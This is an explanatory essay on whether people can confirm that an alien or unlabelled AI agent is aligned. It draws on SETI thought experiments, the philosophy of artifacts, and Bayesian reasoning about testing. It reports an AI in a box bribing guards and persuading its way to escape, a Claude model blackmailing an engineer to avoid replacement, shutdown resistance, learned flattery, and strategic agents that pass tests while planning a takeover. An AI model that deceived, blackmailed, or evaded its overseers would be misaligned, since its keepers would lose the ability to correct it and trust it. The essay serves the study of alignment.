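# Whether humans can confirm that an alien or AI agent was built to be aligned with human interests

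## An unknown intelligence that says it was made to help

An AI agent is aligned, in the broad sense, when it is disposed to act in accordance with human interests, including in situations it has not yet met. Most work on alignment is about what an agent's builders should aim for, how they should train it, and how they might notice that something has gone wrong. People who come across an agent that somebody else has already built face a different problem. They did not see it being made. They have only the agent and perhaps a statement from its makers that it will serve human interests, and they have to decide how far to believe that statement before they let the agent do anything important.

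The simplest form of this problem comes from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), in which astronomers look for signals and other traces of technology from beyond Earth. Suppose a radio telescope picks up a long message containing an AI program, which we will call the received program. In an accompanying note, the senders say they made it to help whoever runs it and promise that it will end poverty, disease and hunger. We could not look up the senders' reputation or take them to court. They may have died out long ago, and if they are alive, questioning them would be slow. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) point out in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* that an exchange with a planet only 50 light years away takes a hundred years. Any reply would also come from the same senders who wrote the note.

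### A box on the Moon

Nobody has received such a message, but several people have thought about what would happen if someone did. In *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (2018), the astronomer Michael Hippke and the physicist John Learned imagine one with a header that begins "We are friends. The galactic library is attached." The library is an AI that will learn the reader's language and answer questions, and the message includes instructions for running it. Hippke and Learned assume the recipients can take every precaution they want. A small government group keeps the message secret, builds a computer in a box on the Moon to run the code, and sets up remote-controlled fusion bombs so that it can end the experiment at any moment.

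Conversation is the weak point in containing the AI. The program is useless unless someone talks to it, and talking leads to bargaining. The AI might offer a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing capacity, which looks like a good bargain. If the cure consists of blueprints for nanobots, the researchers have to decide whether to build and release something they do not understand. The AI may also make a private offer to a guard whose daughter is dying. News spreads, and people on Earth start to campaign for the AI's release.

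Hippke and Learned conclude that the AI will escape at some point, because the risk accumulates over time. The arithmetic works if the chance of escape stays constant. If that chance is *p* each year, the probability that the AI is still confined after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a yearly risk of 1%, that probability is about 37% after one century and 5% after three. If the keepers improved quickly enough, the yearly risk could shrink towards zero and the total might stay small. Hippke and Learned assume that this won't happen, and that the AI is clever enough to persuade people who know they should not listen. But their case can survive with weaker versions of both assumptions. If the box might fail, the recipients' safety depends partly on what the program would do outside it, so they still need to know whether the header is true.

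Could the recipients read the message and leave the program alone? Perhaps, though the line between reading and running is less clean than it looks. The senders might have compressed a long message to get more of it across, and then the recipients would need to execute the senders' own decompression routine, billions of instructions of it, before there was anything to read. (Hippke and Learned still favour reading whatever arrives, since they judge the risk very small and the possible benefit very large.)

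### Where the idea comes from

The scenario is about as old as SETI. In 1961, a year after the first radio search for alien signals, the BBC broadcast *A for Andromeda*, a serial by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the producer John Elliot. In it, scientists receive instructions for building an advanced computer, along with a program to run on it. Once built, the computer tells them how to make a living being, whom they call Andromeda. She designs missiles that protect Britain from a hostile power and an enzyme that heals injured cells. The government is so pleased with both that it ignores the one scientist who distrusts the machine. The computer then corrupts the enzyme's formula, and the researchers working with the enzyme fall ill.

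The roboticist Hans Moravec told a starker version in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In Turchin's account of it in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, people download a program from space that promises them opportunities. The program deceives them, makes millions of copies of itself, destroys its owners, and uses the planet's resources to send more copies to other worlds.

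Richard Carrigan of the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory brought the worry into the scientific literature with *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004). He thought a computer virus in an alien signal might spread through SETI@home, a project that was passing telescope data to millions of volunteers' home computers. Programmers objected that a virus has to fit the machine it attacks, and that aliens could not know how human machines work. *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (Cooper, 2026) makes the same point with the example of Windows viruses, which usually leave Macs unharmed. This is a good answer to the fear of viruses, but not to a program that arrives with a description of the computer it needs and a reason for building one. Carrigan came closer to that possibility in a second paper. He estimated that an education through graduate school would fit into 1 to 10 gigabytes, which a sender could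 transmit with few resources, and warned that a message could easily be too large for its "underlying intent" to be apparent (quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal*, 2006).

In his 2005 blog post *Can we run an Alien AI?*, the internet entrepreneur Brad Templeton imagines a signal that describes a computer architecture and then supplies a huge program too complex to decipher. He asks, "could we dare run it?" Templeton points out that an AI seeking to grow would have reason to broadcast itself for other species to run, since it could then use their resources to build more computers and transmitters. It might also provide wonderful benefits to its hosts, or it might not.

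Turchin's account is the most detailed of these. His hostile message contains a beacon to attract attention, an introduction to the senders' language, plans for a simple computer, the code, and a bait. One of the baits he lists is "the humanitarian aid con", in which the senders admit that the program is an AI but lie about its goals, calling it a gift that will solve all medical and energy problems. He accepts that such an offer could be sincere. But he thinks sincere offers would be rare, however kind most civilisations are, because a civilisation that a self-copying program had taken over would send far more signals. Humanity spends about a hundred-millionth of its resources on sending messages to the stars, and an infected civilisation would spend a large share, so Turchin reckons that it would send ten million times as many signals as a healthy one. If there were one infected civilisation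 for every ten million healthy ones, a listener would be as likely to hear from an infected civilisation as from a healthy one. The ratio comes from dividing a guess about infected civilisations by an extrapolation from Earth, and no observation supports either. The argument does show that the proportion of senders who are friendly could be very different from the proportion of messages that are.

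Some people in the field doubt that we could understand an alien message at all. The SETI Institute, a research organisation in California, replied to Hippke and Learned in *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet* (2018) that a real message would probably be as opaque to us as a digital television signal would have been to Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer. Turchin answers that the simplest computers are nearly universal, since a basic design needs only a handful of commands, and that senders could teach the rest with pictures, which he has no doubt we would recognise. An exercise called *A Sign in Space* gives some reason to doubt that. Its organisers broadcast a simulated alien message and invited the public to decode it. Although humans had designed the message, the thousands of people who took part extracted the signal within days but needed another year to decipher the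 image inside it, a diagram of amino acids.

Michael Garrett, the radio astronomer who relates this episode, warns in *Beyond the Beacon* (2026) that a decoding system trained only on human languages and images may impose familiar meanings on data that do not warrant them, and that its output can be fluent and still wrong. The recipients of a friendly note would therefore first have to ask whether the friendliness came from the signal or from their decoder. In the case of the received program, we assume that they have read the note correctly, but they still have to determine whether it is true.

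### The unlabelled model

*All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (McConnell, 2021) examines what senders could convey by putting programs into a message instead of static content. Garrett, describing McConnell's work, writes that such software would in effect be a large language model from another civilisation, both valuable and unpredictable once someone ran it. The comparison matters because people already exchange large language models as files, and a stranger can publish one.

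Suppose a capable AI model appears on a public website, and nobody knows who posted it. It comes with no record of its training, only a line or two from its makers assuring users that they built it to be helpful and safe. This unlabelled model is less strange than the received program in most respects. It runs on ordinary chips and writes ordinary English, its makers are presumably human, and an investigator might one day find them. Until then, its users are in much the same position as the astronomers, with a finished agent and an unsupported claim about its purpose.

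Reading the code of ordinary software often shows what it will do. If a line in a bank's program blocks any withdrawal larger than the balance, an auditor who reads that line knows what will happen when a customer asks for too much. A language model also has code, but it mostly describes how to multiply and add very long lists of numbers, and those numbers determine what the model does. Engineers call them weights, and a large model has many billions. Each weight sets how strongly one quantity inside the model influences another. In a typical step, the model multiplies each input by its own weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. It does this an enormous number of times to produce a single word.

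Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They come out of training, which begins with more or less random numbers. The computer shows the model a piece of text, has it predict what comes next, and calculates an error *L* that is large when the prediction is bad. Then it nudges every weight *w* slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes as that one weight changes, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. After a great many of these steps, the model predicts text well. Developers then usually turn it into an assistant by training it further, on examples of the answers they want or with scores for good and bad behaviour.

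Developers choose the data and the scoring, and training finds weights that score well. No one writes down a goal at any step. If the finished model has something like a goal, it is spread across many weights that also affect other behavior, so an auditor can't point to a line that states it. Researchers have tools that recover part of this structure, but someone who has only the file can know every weight exactly and still be unable to tell what the model will do when it matters.

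Instead, people mostly evaluate the finished model by giving it tasks or staged situations and scoring what it does. In a well-known case that Cooper mentions, Anthropic, which developed the Claude models, tested Claude Opus 4 in a fictional setting where the model faced replacement, and found it willing to blackmail an engineer over an extramarital affair. Anthropic needed the test to discover this, even though it had made the model and had its training records. The users of the unlabelled model could run the same kind of test without such records.

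### Three questions in one

"How can we tell if an alien AI is benign or malevolent?" Cooper asks, and most people would put it that way. This combines three questions: whether its makers built it for our good, whether it is good for us now, and whether it will stay so. A note like the one that comes with the received program is only about the makers' purpose, but a hopeful reader can easily take it as an answer to all three.

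The answers can differ. Makers with the best intentions may fail. Turchin describes a program that begins as a research project, meant to send its findings home without harming anyone, but mutates as it spreads and becomes "cancerous". Makers may also succeed at something that is good by their standards but not by ours. Baum and his co-authors distinguish selfish civilisations from universalist ones, which give equal weight to whatever they value wherever it occurs. A universalist civilisation that wanted as much life as possible in the galaxy would have no special concern for human life.

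A program can also help people without having been made to. A civilisation might compile an encyclopedia only for its own descendants, and we could still learn medicine from it. Templeton's self-broadcasting AI might cure its hosts' diseases while using them to spread. People in these cases would be wrong to infer that anyone had meant the program to help them, even though their reports that it was doing so would be correct.

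An agent's help today also doesn't settle whether it will help later. Hoyle's enzyme healed cells until the computer altered the formula. The AI in the box on the Moon hands over its cure for cancer while it has little power and its keepers have fusion bombs. It would face different conditions after its release. The unlabelled model might work faultlessly for a year as a coding assistant and then get a job with access to a company's bank accounts. How it behaves there depends partly on what the model is like today, since a disposition can exist before anything brings it out. It also depends on how later training or copying might change the model.

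Which of these answers a person needs depends on what they want to do. Someone who asks the received program for a mathematical proof, and can check it reliably, can use the result without knowing anything about the senders. Someone who asks it for nanobots they cannot understand is relying on its aims, and someone who gives it control of a power grid relies on them for as long as it keeps control. Wrongly trusting the program could lead to human extinction, according to Hippke and Learned, and wrongly rejecting it could mean throwing away a cure for cancer.

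Whoever decides may also be unable to reverse the decision. Garrett observes that people cannot withdraw such content once it has spread widely. The same is true of an AI model's published weights, which anyone can copy before a doubt arises. Garrett also expects states and large companies to race to decode and use the content, with no obligation on the companies to disclose what they find. The rules that astronomers have agreed on would spread a received program further. In June 2026 the International Academy of Astronautics issued an updated *Declaration of Principles* for SETI, which calls on the discoverers of a confirmed signal to report it openly, including any information they detect in it, and to send no reply until international consultations have taken place. It contains no rule about running a program that the signal might carry.

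## What "built to be aligned with human interests" means

Someone who believes that an agent was "built to be aligned with human interests" believes three things. Its makers intended it to act in our interests (design intent). They succeeded, meaning that their work gave it the disposition to do so. And it still has that disposition (present alignment).

Builders can't be said to have succeeded in aligning an agent with human interests unless they tried to, but they can try and fail, and an agent that was aligned at first may change later. Even when they get the result they intended, it may owe more to luck than to skill. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, recalls that Charles Goodyear was trying to develop vulcanized rubber when he spilled a mixture on a hot stove and got it. A civilisation trying to build a kind AI could also get one by luck, and we would be wrong to conclude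 that its engineers knew how to make another.

AI researchers often use "alignment" for something other than an agent's relation to human interests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common definition: an AI's goals, values and behaviour should match what its "human creators or operators" intended. It adds that scientists know little about what goals, if any, today's systems have, so in practice most research examines only whether an AI behaves as intended. If we extend that standard to alien creators, a program that deceives and kills its hosts would count as aligned if its senders wanted that. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes another concept, in which an aligned AI reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. A program received from aliens could meet that standard while helping one government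 rule everybody else. People deciding whether to run such a program need to know how it would treat human beings, which neither definition covers.

### Four agents

Suppose a small company successfully trained the unlabelled model to be helpful and then went bankrupt, and a former employee posted the weights and forgot about them. In that case, the makers built this agent for us and it is aligned. The two lines that come with the file are true, though nobody who downloads it can tell yet.

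Now suppose that the company was just as sincere but failed. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (Fourie, 2025) reviews research in which such failures mostly take two forms. The makers may score the wrong thing. For example, if they reward the model whenever users report that they are satisfied, they may get a model that is good at making people say so. Or the makers may score the right thing, but the model may learn a different goal that happened to earn the same score during training. When circumstances change, the model keeps its abilities and uses them for the wrong goal.

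A bad result doesn't prove that an agent is misaligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. It also warns that people can easily reconstruct an intention afterwards. An "intention" may be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, a consequence the makers expected, or an outcome they would have endorsed. A defender who can choose among these after the damage is done can call almost any damage unintended. If the received program ended malaria by poisoning every lake, its admirers could still say that the senders meant well. The claim about design intent is definite only if we settle what the makers intended without looking at the results.

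An agent may also be aligned with human interests even if its makers did not consider humans. Suppose a civilisation built a program to nurse its own sick, and the program leaked into space with the civilisation's other radio traffic. If the program treats anyone who is ill and asks for help as a patient, it may care for us as well as it cared for them. We would then lose a good nurse if we rejected it because it was not built for us.

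In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an agent that nobody built, in a story that Millikan (1996) quotes in *On Swampkinds*. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, walks home, appears to greet Davidson's friends in English and seems to write articles on philosophy, and no one can tell him from Davidson. Davidson thought that Swampman still cannot recognise the friends, since he has never met them, and does not mean anything by the sounds he makes.

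In an AI version, a power surge fills a blank drive with random bits that happen to match the weights of a well-aligned model exactly. If the model has a billion weights of 16 bits each, the probability of a match is 2^(−16,000,000,000), or about one in a number with 4.8 billion digits. This won't happen, but if it did, the swamp file would do exactly what the original does when both ran on the same machine with the same inputs and random numbers. If the original is disposed to act in human interests, so is the swamp file, although nobody intended or achieved that.

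As long as alignment means a disposition to act, an agent's history is no part of it. One might object that alignment involves caring about people, and that a thing with no past cannot care about anything. Millikan would probably accept the second claim, since she holds that Swampman "thinks not at all" because nothing in his head is there for a purpose. She may be right, but if the swamp file would save the same lives as the original in every situation, the people it saved would have no reason to mind.

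Millikan's paper helps explain why history can still be evidence. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of the same genes and natural selection keeps removing the ones that work badly. Swampman has no such relatives, so nothing we know about humans as a species gives us a causal reason to expect anything of him. Like the student, someone who discovered that the unlabelled model descended from a well-studied family could reason from what its relatives do. The users of the swamp file would have no other model to reason from unless they happened to find the one it matches.

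### What an artifact is for

Saying that somebody built a thing *to* do something attributes a purpose to it, and philosophers disagree about where artifacts get their purposes. The most natural answer is the maker's intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* traces the standard definition of an artifact, an object that someone intentionally makes for some purpose, back to Aristotle. The philosopher Karen Neander thinks it is enough that the designer selects the thing for an effect they believe or hope it will have. On her view, senders who meant to make a helper made something that is for helping, even if it never helps anyone. The swamp file has no purpose, at least until someone picks it up with one in mind.

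Eaton rejects this, arguing that goals exist in makers' minds and that it would take something like magic to put them in an object. Makers can also be wrong about what their products are for. Edison expected people to use his phonograph for dictation, talking clocks and preserving the last words of the dying, and he resisted its use for music. Teflon came from a failed attempt to make a refrigerant. The complaint about magic is not very persuasive, since a purpose could be a relation between a thing and its maker. A present can be for your sister without any change to the present itself. The examples of changed and accidental purposes are harder to answer.

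Juvshik (2021), in *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, argues that something belongs to an artifact kind, such as chairs or cars, only if it is the successful product of an intention to make something of that kind. But the intention can come after the object exists. Spencer Silver was trying to make a strong industrial adhesive and got a weak one, and about ten years passed before Art Fry thought of putting it on the back of pieces of paper. For Juvshik, Post-it adhesive began with Fry, who appropriated Silver's failed adhesive for a new use. Juvshik also denies that an exact duplicate of a 2006 Honda Civic, assembled by lightning in a swamp, would be a car, though it might become one if he put gas in it and drove it away.

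By this reasoning, we could make the received program into a helper for humans by adopting it as one, whatever its senders wanted. That would be a cheap way of making the claim true, and it would do nothing for our safety, because adopting a program does not change how it behaves. (Juvshik himself observes that he can't appropriate a tree branch as a combustion engine.)

Eaton prefers to look at selection history, an approach Ruth Millikan developed for living things. A trait's function is whatever its earlier versions did that explains why the trait was passed on, so the function of hearts is to pump blood. Artifacts acquire functions in a similar way, through people who copy the versions that serve them well and drop the rest. Such a function can change even when the trait's shape stays the same. Breeders originally selected Basset Hounds for tracking small game, and the dogs' long ears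 trapped scent. Today breeders keep the ears because people find them cute.

On this theory, a thing's origin still matters, but its makers' hopes matter less than the reasons others kept copying it. Suppose kind senders wrote the program we received, hosts on a thousand planets rebroadcast it with small changes, and the versions with the most impressive medicine spread furthest. The medicine might still be good, but its function would now include getting the program copied, even if the senders' original note was sincere.

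New things are a problem for this account because they have no earlier versions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan deals with this by letting functions pass from a mechanism to its products. A chameleon may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has turned before, but that brown is still for camouflage, because evolution selected the colour-changing mechanism for matching the animal to its surroundings. Our capacity to form intentions also has an evolved function, which is to bring about whatever we intend. So if someone intends to make a can opener, the result is for opening cans even if the design is new and doesn't work. This means the account still relies on the maker's intention for every first attempt. The philosopher Beth Preston leaves that intention out of her theory, so she has to accept that a failed prototype has no function.

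She also discusses fertility talismans, which people have kept copying even though, as far as we know, they have never increased fertility. It would be strange to deny that the talismans are for fertility, but they cannot have acquired that function by being selected for their success. A civilisation might likewise broadcast a helper program that has never helped anyone, and the program would still be for helping strangers in the same sense.

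Other philosophers look at how people use a thing now, not at its history. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) discusses Daniel Dennett's examples of a buyer who uses an old iron as a doorstop and a sailor who anchors a boat with a mainframe computer. Dennett thought the designers' intentions were irrelevant in such cases. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) similarly suggests that AI-generated text can count as law if a community uses it as law, even with no author's intention behind it. If present use decides what a thing is for, its origin does not matter, and the swamp file becomes a helper as soon as people use it as one.

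Eaton objects that this confuses what a thing is for with what happens to it. In one survey, only one paper clip in ten ever held papers together, but that is still what paper clips are for. Present use or capacity also can't account for malfunction, since a thing that couldn't do its job would not have that job. The objection is serious for anybody who runs the received program. If the program served us well for ten years and then attacked us, we would want to know whether it had broken down or whether attacking us had been its purpose all along. We might try to repair it in the first case and should expect more attacks in the second. We could not tell which case we were in if we knew only how people had been using the program.

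In their note, the senders report what they meant to make, so "built to" there naturally refers to the maker's intention. For a program that others have copied many times, selection history is probably a better guide than the maker's intention to what the program will tend to do.

### Whether training designs anything

Since developers do not set a model's weights by hand, it is unclear which of its traits they designed. Juvshik considers an automatic frozen yogurt factory, whose owners intend the yogurt indirectly by intending a factory that will make it. By the same logic, a helpful manner that developers trained into a model counts as designed. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4 was willing to blackmail an engineer, but that trait does not count as designed because nobody aimed for it. Juvshik is less sure about a learning program that teaches itself to make yogurt. He suggests that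 its programmer may be like an inventor who works by trial and error, or that someone may adopt the result as yogurt afterwards.

Judging design by selection history gives a different list of designed traits. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection, in which an arrangement of weights gets its function from helping to reduce the model's error. According to the paper, there is no reason why it should matter that adjustments to weights, unlike genetic mutations, are not random. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) says it is less clear that training involves the right kind of selection, but notes that on some prominent theories learning would suffice instead.

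In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue that a product's function can change when its maker modifies it for a new use. Play-Doh was a wallpaper cleaner that children began to play with, and it became a toy when the manufacturer improved it for play with new colours and moulds. WD-40 was made to drive water out of machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company does not seem to have altered the formula for that purpose, so on their account it remains a water displacer. A language model starts out predicting text, and when developers train it further to answer questions, its function changes as Play-Doh's did.

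If that is right, a model can have functions its developers never wanted. Suppose the people who rate its answers score flattering ones slightly higher. Training will reinforce flattery because it scores well, and flattering users will become one of the model's functions, even though its developers consider it a defect.

Fourie describes traits that nobody selects directly but that follow from an agent's task. He borrows Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, that certain conditions have to hold if a certain end is to come about. A program that has to run a hospital for a century needs electricity and has to stay switched on, so it may gather resources and resist shutdown although no one asked it to. Other behaviour can arise by accident from the combination of training, user requests and infrastructure. Makers could honestly say they built an agent to help, not to resist shutdown, and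 its resistance could still be a consequence of the help they asked for.

### Makers who had never heard of humans

The words "human interests" are vague even when the makers are human. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that humanity's best interests are neither well defined nor consistent, and cites wars and trade disputes as evidence that humanity has no single goal. The phrase still has some meaning, since nearly everyone has an interest in not dying of an infection, and a promise to end poverty, disease and hunger addresses many shared interests. But the phrase gives little guidance where people's interests conflict. The note with the received program offers help to "whoever runs it", who may be the small group with the box on the Moon.

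The senders may also never have heard of us. A signal from the Andromeda galaxy takes about 2.5 million years to arrive, which is much longer than our species has existed, so its senders could not have intended to serve human beings in particular. They could still have intended to serve whoever received the signal, just as people who stock a mountain hut with food intend it for anyone caught in a storm. A hiker who eats the food is right to think that they left it for people like her. If we receive the program, we fit the senders' description, and in that sense they may have built it for us.

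Humans could easily fit the description, but the senders would also need some idea of what helps us. The owners of the hut know what hikers eat, whereas the senders know nothing about us and might assume that what helps them would help us too. If they thrive in warm seas of ammonia, a program that gave us the same would kill us, even if they sincerely meant to help. Juvshik borrows an example from the psychologist Paul Bloom, in which someone sets out to make a chair and pushes some dirt into a little pile. The result isn't a chair, partly because the person has no proper idea of what chairs are. Similarly, senders whose idea of help was that far from ours would not have made a helper for humans, however much they wanted to.

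The makers could instead have built the program to find out what its hosts need and provide it. Millikan's chameleon example suggests how such a program could have the function of helping humans even if none of its makers had any notion of a human. A chameleon's colour-changing mechanism has the function of matching whatever the animal sits on, so when it sits on a brown log, its new colour has the function of matching that log. In the same way, a program with the function of serving its hosts would, on Earth, have the function of serving us. This is the best sense we can give to the claim that the program was built to be aligned with human interests if its makers did not know we existed.

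But it is very uncertain whether senders with this good intention would succeed. They could test the program on themselves and on any other species they had met, but not on humans, so we would run the first human trial. The danger is that the program would remain capable in unfamiliar conditions but pursue the wrong goal. For example, if its earlier hosts all turned blue when they were in pain, it might have learned to stop when a host turned blue, so it would continue even if we screamed.

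### Whether the beneficiaries could tell

Even if the program did serve us, we might not be able to tell. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines the reverse case, in which humans have been aligned with ants' interests by the ants themselves, and asks what success would look like. He requires the humans to do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, which may differ from what humans think is good for ants. The essay contains seven short memoirs by ant-aligned humans, each with a different version of alignment.

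In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for ant colonies and spear anteaters, both of which ants could appreciate. But these humans never study disease, and when an epidemic breaks out they carry on with their usual tasks while colonies collapse. In the second, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters beside ant colonies, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals next to the ants. Some of the anteaters eat many ants before they die. An ant that counted only dead anteaters would think things were going well. It has no concept of an anteater farm, so nobody could explain to it what was wrong, even afterwards.

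The ants might respond by allowing only actions that they can recognise. In the fifth memoir, the humans have identified the fungus that is killing the colonies, and they lead infected ants away from the others. They are not allowed to develop an antifungal, because no ant could understand it, and many colonies die. In the seventh memoir, the humans may do whatever the ants would want if they understood the options. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has concluded that the ants would probably like some ants to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. The council's members disagreed, and no ant can settle the matter.

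Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since an ant that could understand it would no longer be much like an ant. The council could decide to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would be following its own view of what is good for ants. "Human interests" is ambiguous in the same way. Senders with firm views about the good life might build a program to give us that life and honestly describe it as help, whether or not we would have chosen it.

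We are not quite in the ants' position. A patient can notice that she has recovered without understanding the drug, and doctors can compare death rates with and without a treatment even when nobody knows how it works. Conitzer allows that human understanding may keep growing with some help from AI, but he sees no reason to be confident that it can reach everything important. We could probably recognise simple benefits such as cured diseases and full granaries. We would have more trouble recognising our equivalent of the anteater farms, because if we lacked the concept for some harm, we would not think to collect statistics on it.

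### Past and present

Design intent and success are facts about the past. A perfect duplicate of an agent can lack both, as the swamp file does, so neither is an intrinsic property of the agent. Evidence about them has to connect the agent with its makers, and might come from witnesses, logs, a company's published statements of intent, or an inference about what sort of maker would produce such an agent. Present alignment is a fact about what the agent would do from now on. People can look for evidence of it in the agent's behaviour and internal workings, but they also need to know what is good for human beings, and they probably know more about that than the senders did.

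Facts about the past can support a conclusion about the present, but only through several steps. Suppose a recipient is 90% sure the makers meant well, thinks makers who mean well succeed half the time, and is 90% sure that an agent built successfully has not changed since. The probability that the agent is aligned because its makers succeeded is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 40%. (It might also be aligned for some other reason, like the nursing program, which would make the total probability of alignment higher.) Perfect proof that the makers meant well would raise the 40% only to 45%.

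## The argument that alignment cannot be confirmed after the fact

People who have only the finished program can try to improve on a figure like 40% by watching what it does, by looking inside it, or by finding out where it came from. A sceptic could argue that none of this will be enough:

1. A strategic agent, which behaves well when it expects to be judged because this serves its other aims, can match an aligned agent on every test it recognises.
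2. Inspecting an agent's code or weights cannot in general settle what it will do.
3. A finished object is compatible with many histories and many purposes.
4. For an unknown intelligence, there is no independent evidence of its history.

Therefore, people who meet an unknown intelligence cannot confirm that it is aligned, or that its makers designed it to be.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra tells a story in which something like premises 1 and 4 holds. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has no adult she can trust. She must hire someone to run the company, invest her money and choose her school, based on an interview or work trial she devises herself, without résumés or references. Some applicants are Saints, who want what is good for her. Others are Sycophants, who will do whatever pleases her in the short term, or Schemers, who want the company for themselves. If she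 asks for five-year plans, she can't tell which is best. She could let each candidate run things for a while and choose the one who made her happiest, but a Sycophant would do well in that trial, and a Schemer would behave well until he had the job.

Premise 1 covers only tests that the agent recognises, so testers could try to test it without its knowledge. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a version of the premise for agents that respond to any sign of a test, however faint. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a superintelligent AI's alignment has to carry over to conditions in which it could kill us, and that nobody can test it thoroughly in those conditions beforehand. An agent that is waiting until it can safely seize power only has to check whether it can do so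 yet. Testers would find that opportunity much harder to fake than a small temptation, such as a wallet left on the pavement.

Premise 2 rests partly on theorems about what no general method can decide about programs, and partly on how little anyone can read in a model's weights. Premise 3 should be familiar from the swamp file. The same bits could have come from kind senders, from senders who wanted hosts, or from nobody. The senders' note does not help against premise 4, because it is like a reference that an applicant has written for himself. (Premise 4 may stop being true of the unlabelled model, whose makers could still turn up.)

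### What would count as confirming it

Whether the argument works depends on what "confirm" means. To a mathematician, it usually means proof, which leaves no possibility that the claim is false. People deciding whether to give the received program control of a power grid could settle for less, but they would need a very high probability that it is aligned. Scientists often say that a result confirms a hypothesis when it only makes the hypothesis more likely. The encyclopedia article *Confirmation Theory* calls this "incremental" confirmation and contrasts it with "absolute" confirmation, in which the probability ends up above some threshold. According to the article, even specialists such as the philosopher Carl Hempel have conflated the two, and it is easy to make the same mistake when a program has just passed a test.

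Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, say that the threshold for confidence should rise with the harm a system could do. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much work is enough for a given level of risk, but no such standard exists for the most advanced AI. In civil aviation, as Strigini (2025) describes in a workshop talk, the chance of catastrophic failure must be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, and regulators want to see this demonstrated before the system goes into service. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can demonstrate this by test-flying one plane. In the 1980s, Bev Littlewood, who studied software reliability, heard Airbus quote a similar figure for its computer-controlled planes in a sales talk and asked how the company knew that the planes met the requirement.

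High assurance is hard to reach even for modest claims. Barrett and his co-authors examined a fragment of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. The fragment's conclusion depended on all seven of its components. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they would have to be 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They doubted that anyone could be that sure of components that involve predicting the future.

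Of the four premises, premise 2 is the most clearly about proof. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator, but engineers can still build particular calculators that are reliable. They think that a sufficiently intelligent agent is different. If a simple procedure could show with certainty that the agent would never decide to harm people, the agent could apply it to itself and know the result of its deliberation before deliberating. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this impossible, but they admit that they are relying on intuition. A person may already know that they will not have ice cream for dinner without having thought about it in detail. They therefore accept that the argument does not rule out very probable predictions. But they argue that when human survival is at stake, it is not enough for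 an agent's safety to be plausible, and any prediction should come with a proven error margin.

Under premise 1, no number of passed tests can prove that an agent is aligned. Passing is still evidence of alignment, because many misaligned agents would fail. Whether passing can also give us high assurance depends on how likely we thought it was, before any testing, that the agent was strategic.

Premises 3 and 4 are mainly about design intent. If an object is compatible with many purposes, nobody can prove its purpose from the object alone, but even very improbable histories can be compatible with the evidence. A can opener found on Mars would be compatible with having been made by lightning. Premise 3 leaves open how probable each history is, so it does not rule out high assurance unless several quite different purposes would have produced much the same object. Premise 4 rules out the usual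 way of choosing between them, looking for records and witnesses. Neither premise shows that we can't confirm alignment, since the swamp file is aligned and has no makers. But a good history would have been one of the better reasons to think an agent is not strategic, and if premise 4 is true, we have to do without it.

### Why passing more tests stops helping

Suppose that before we test the received program, we think there is a 50% chance that it is aligned, a 30% chance that it is misaligned and careless about showing it, and a 20% chance that it is strategic. An aligned program passes a given test 99% of the time, since even a well-meaning agent makes mistakes. A careless one passes 20% of the time, and a strategic one passes 99% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show how the evidence works. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the program is aligned after it passes one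 test is

0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.99) = 0.495 / 0.753 ≈ 66%

If the program's chance of passing does not depend on how earlier tests went, further passes have these effects:

| Tests passed in a row | Aligned | Careless | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 65.7% | 8.0% | 26.3% |
| 2 | 70.2% | 1.7% | 28.1% |
| 3 | 71.2% | 0.4% | 28.5% |
| Limit | 71.4% | 0% | 28.6% |

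The probability that the program is aligned gets closer and closer to 5/7, or about 71%, and never exceeds it. After *n* passes it is

0.5 / (0.7 + 0.3 × (0.2 / 0.99)ⁿ)

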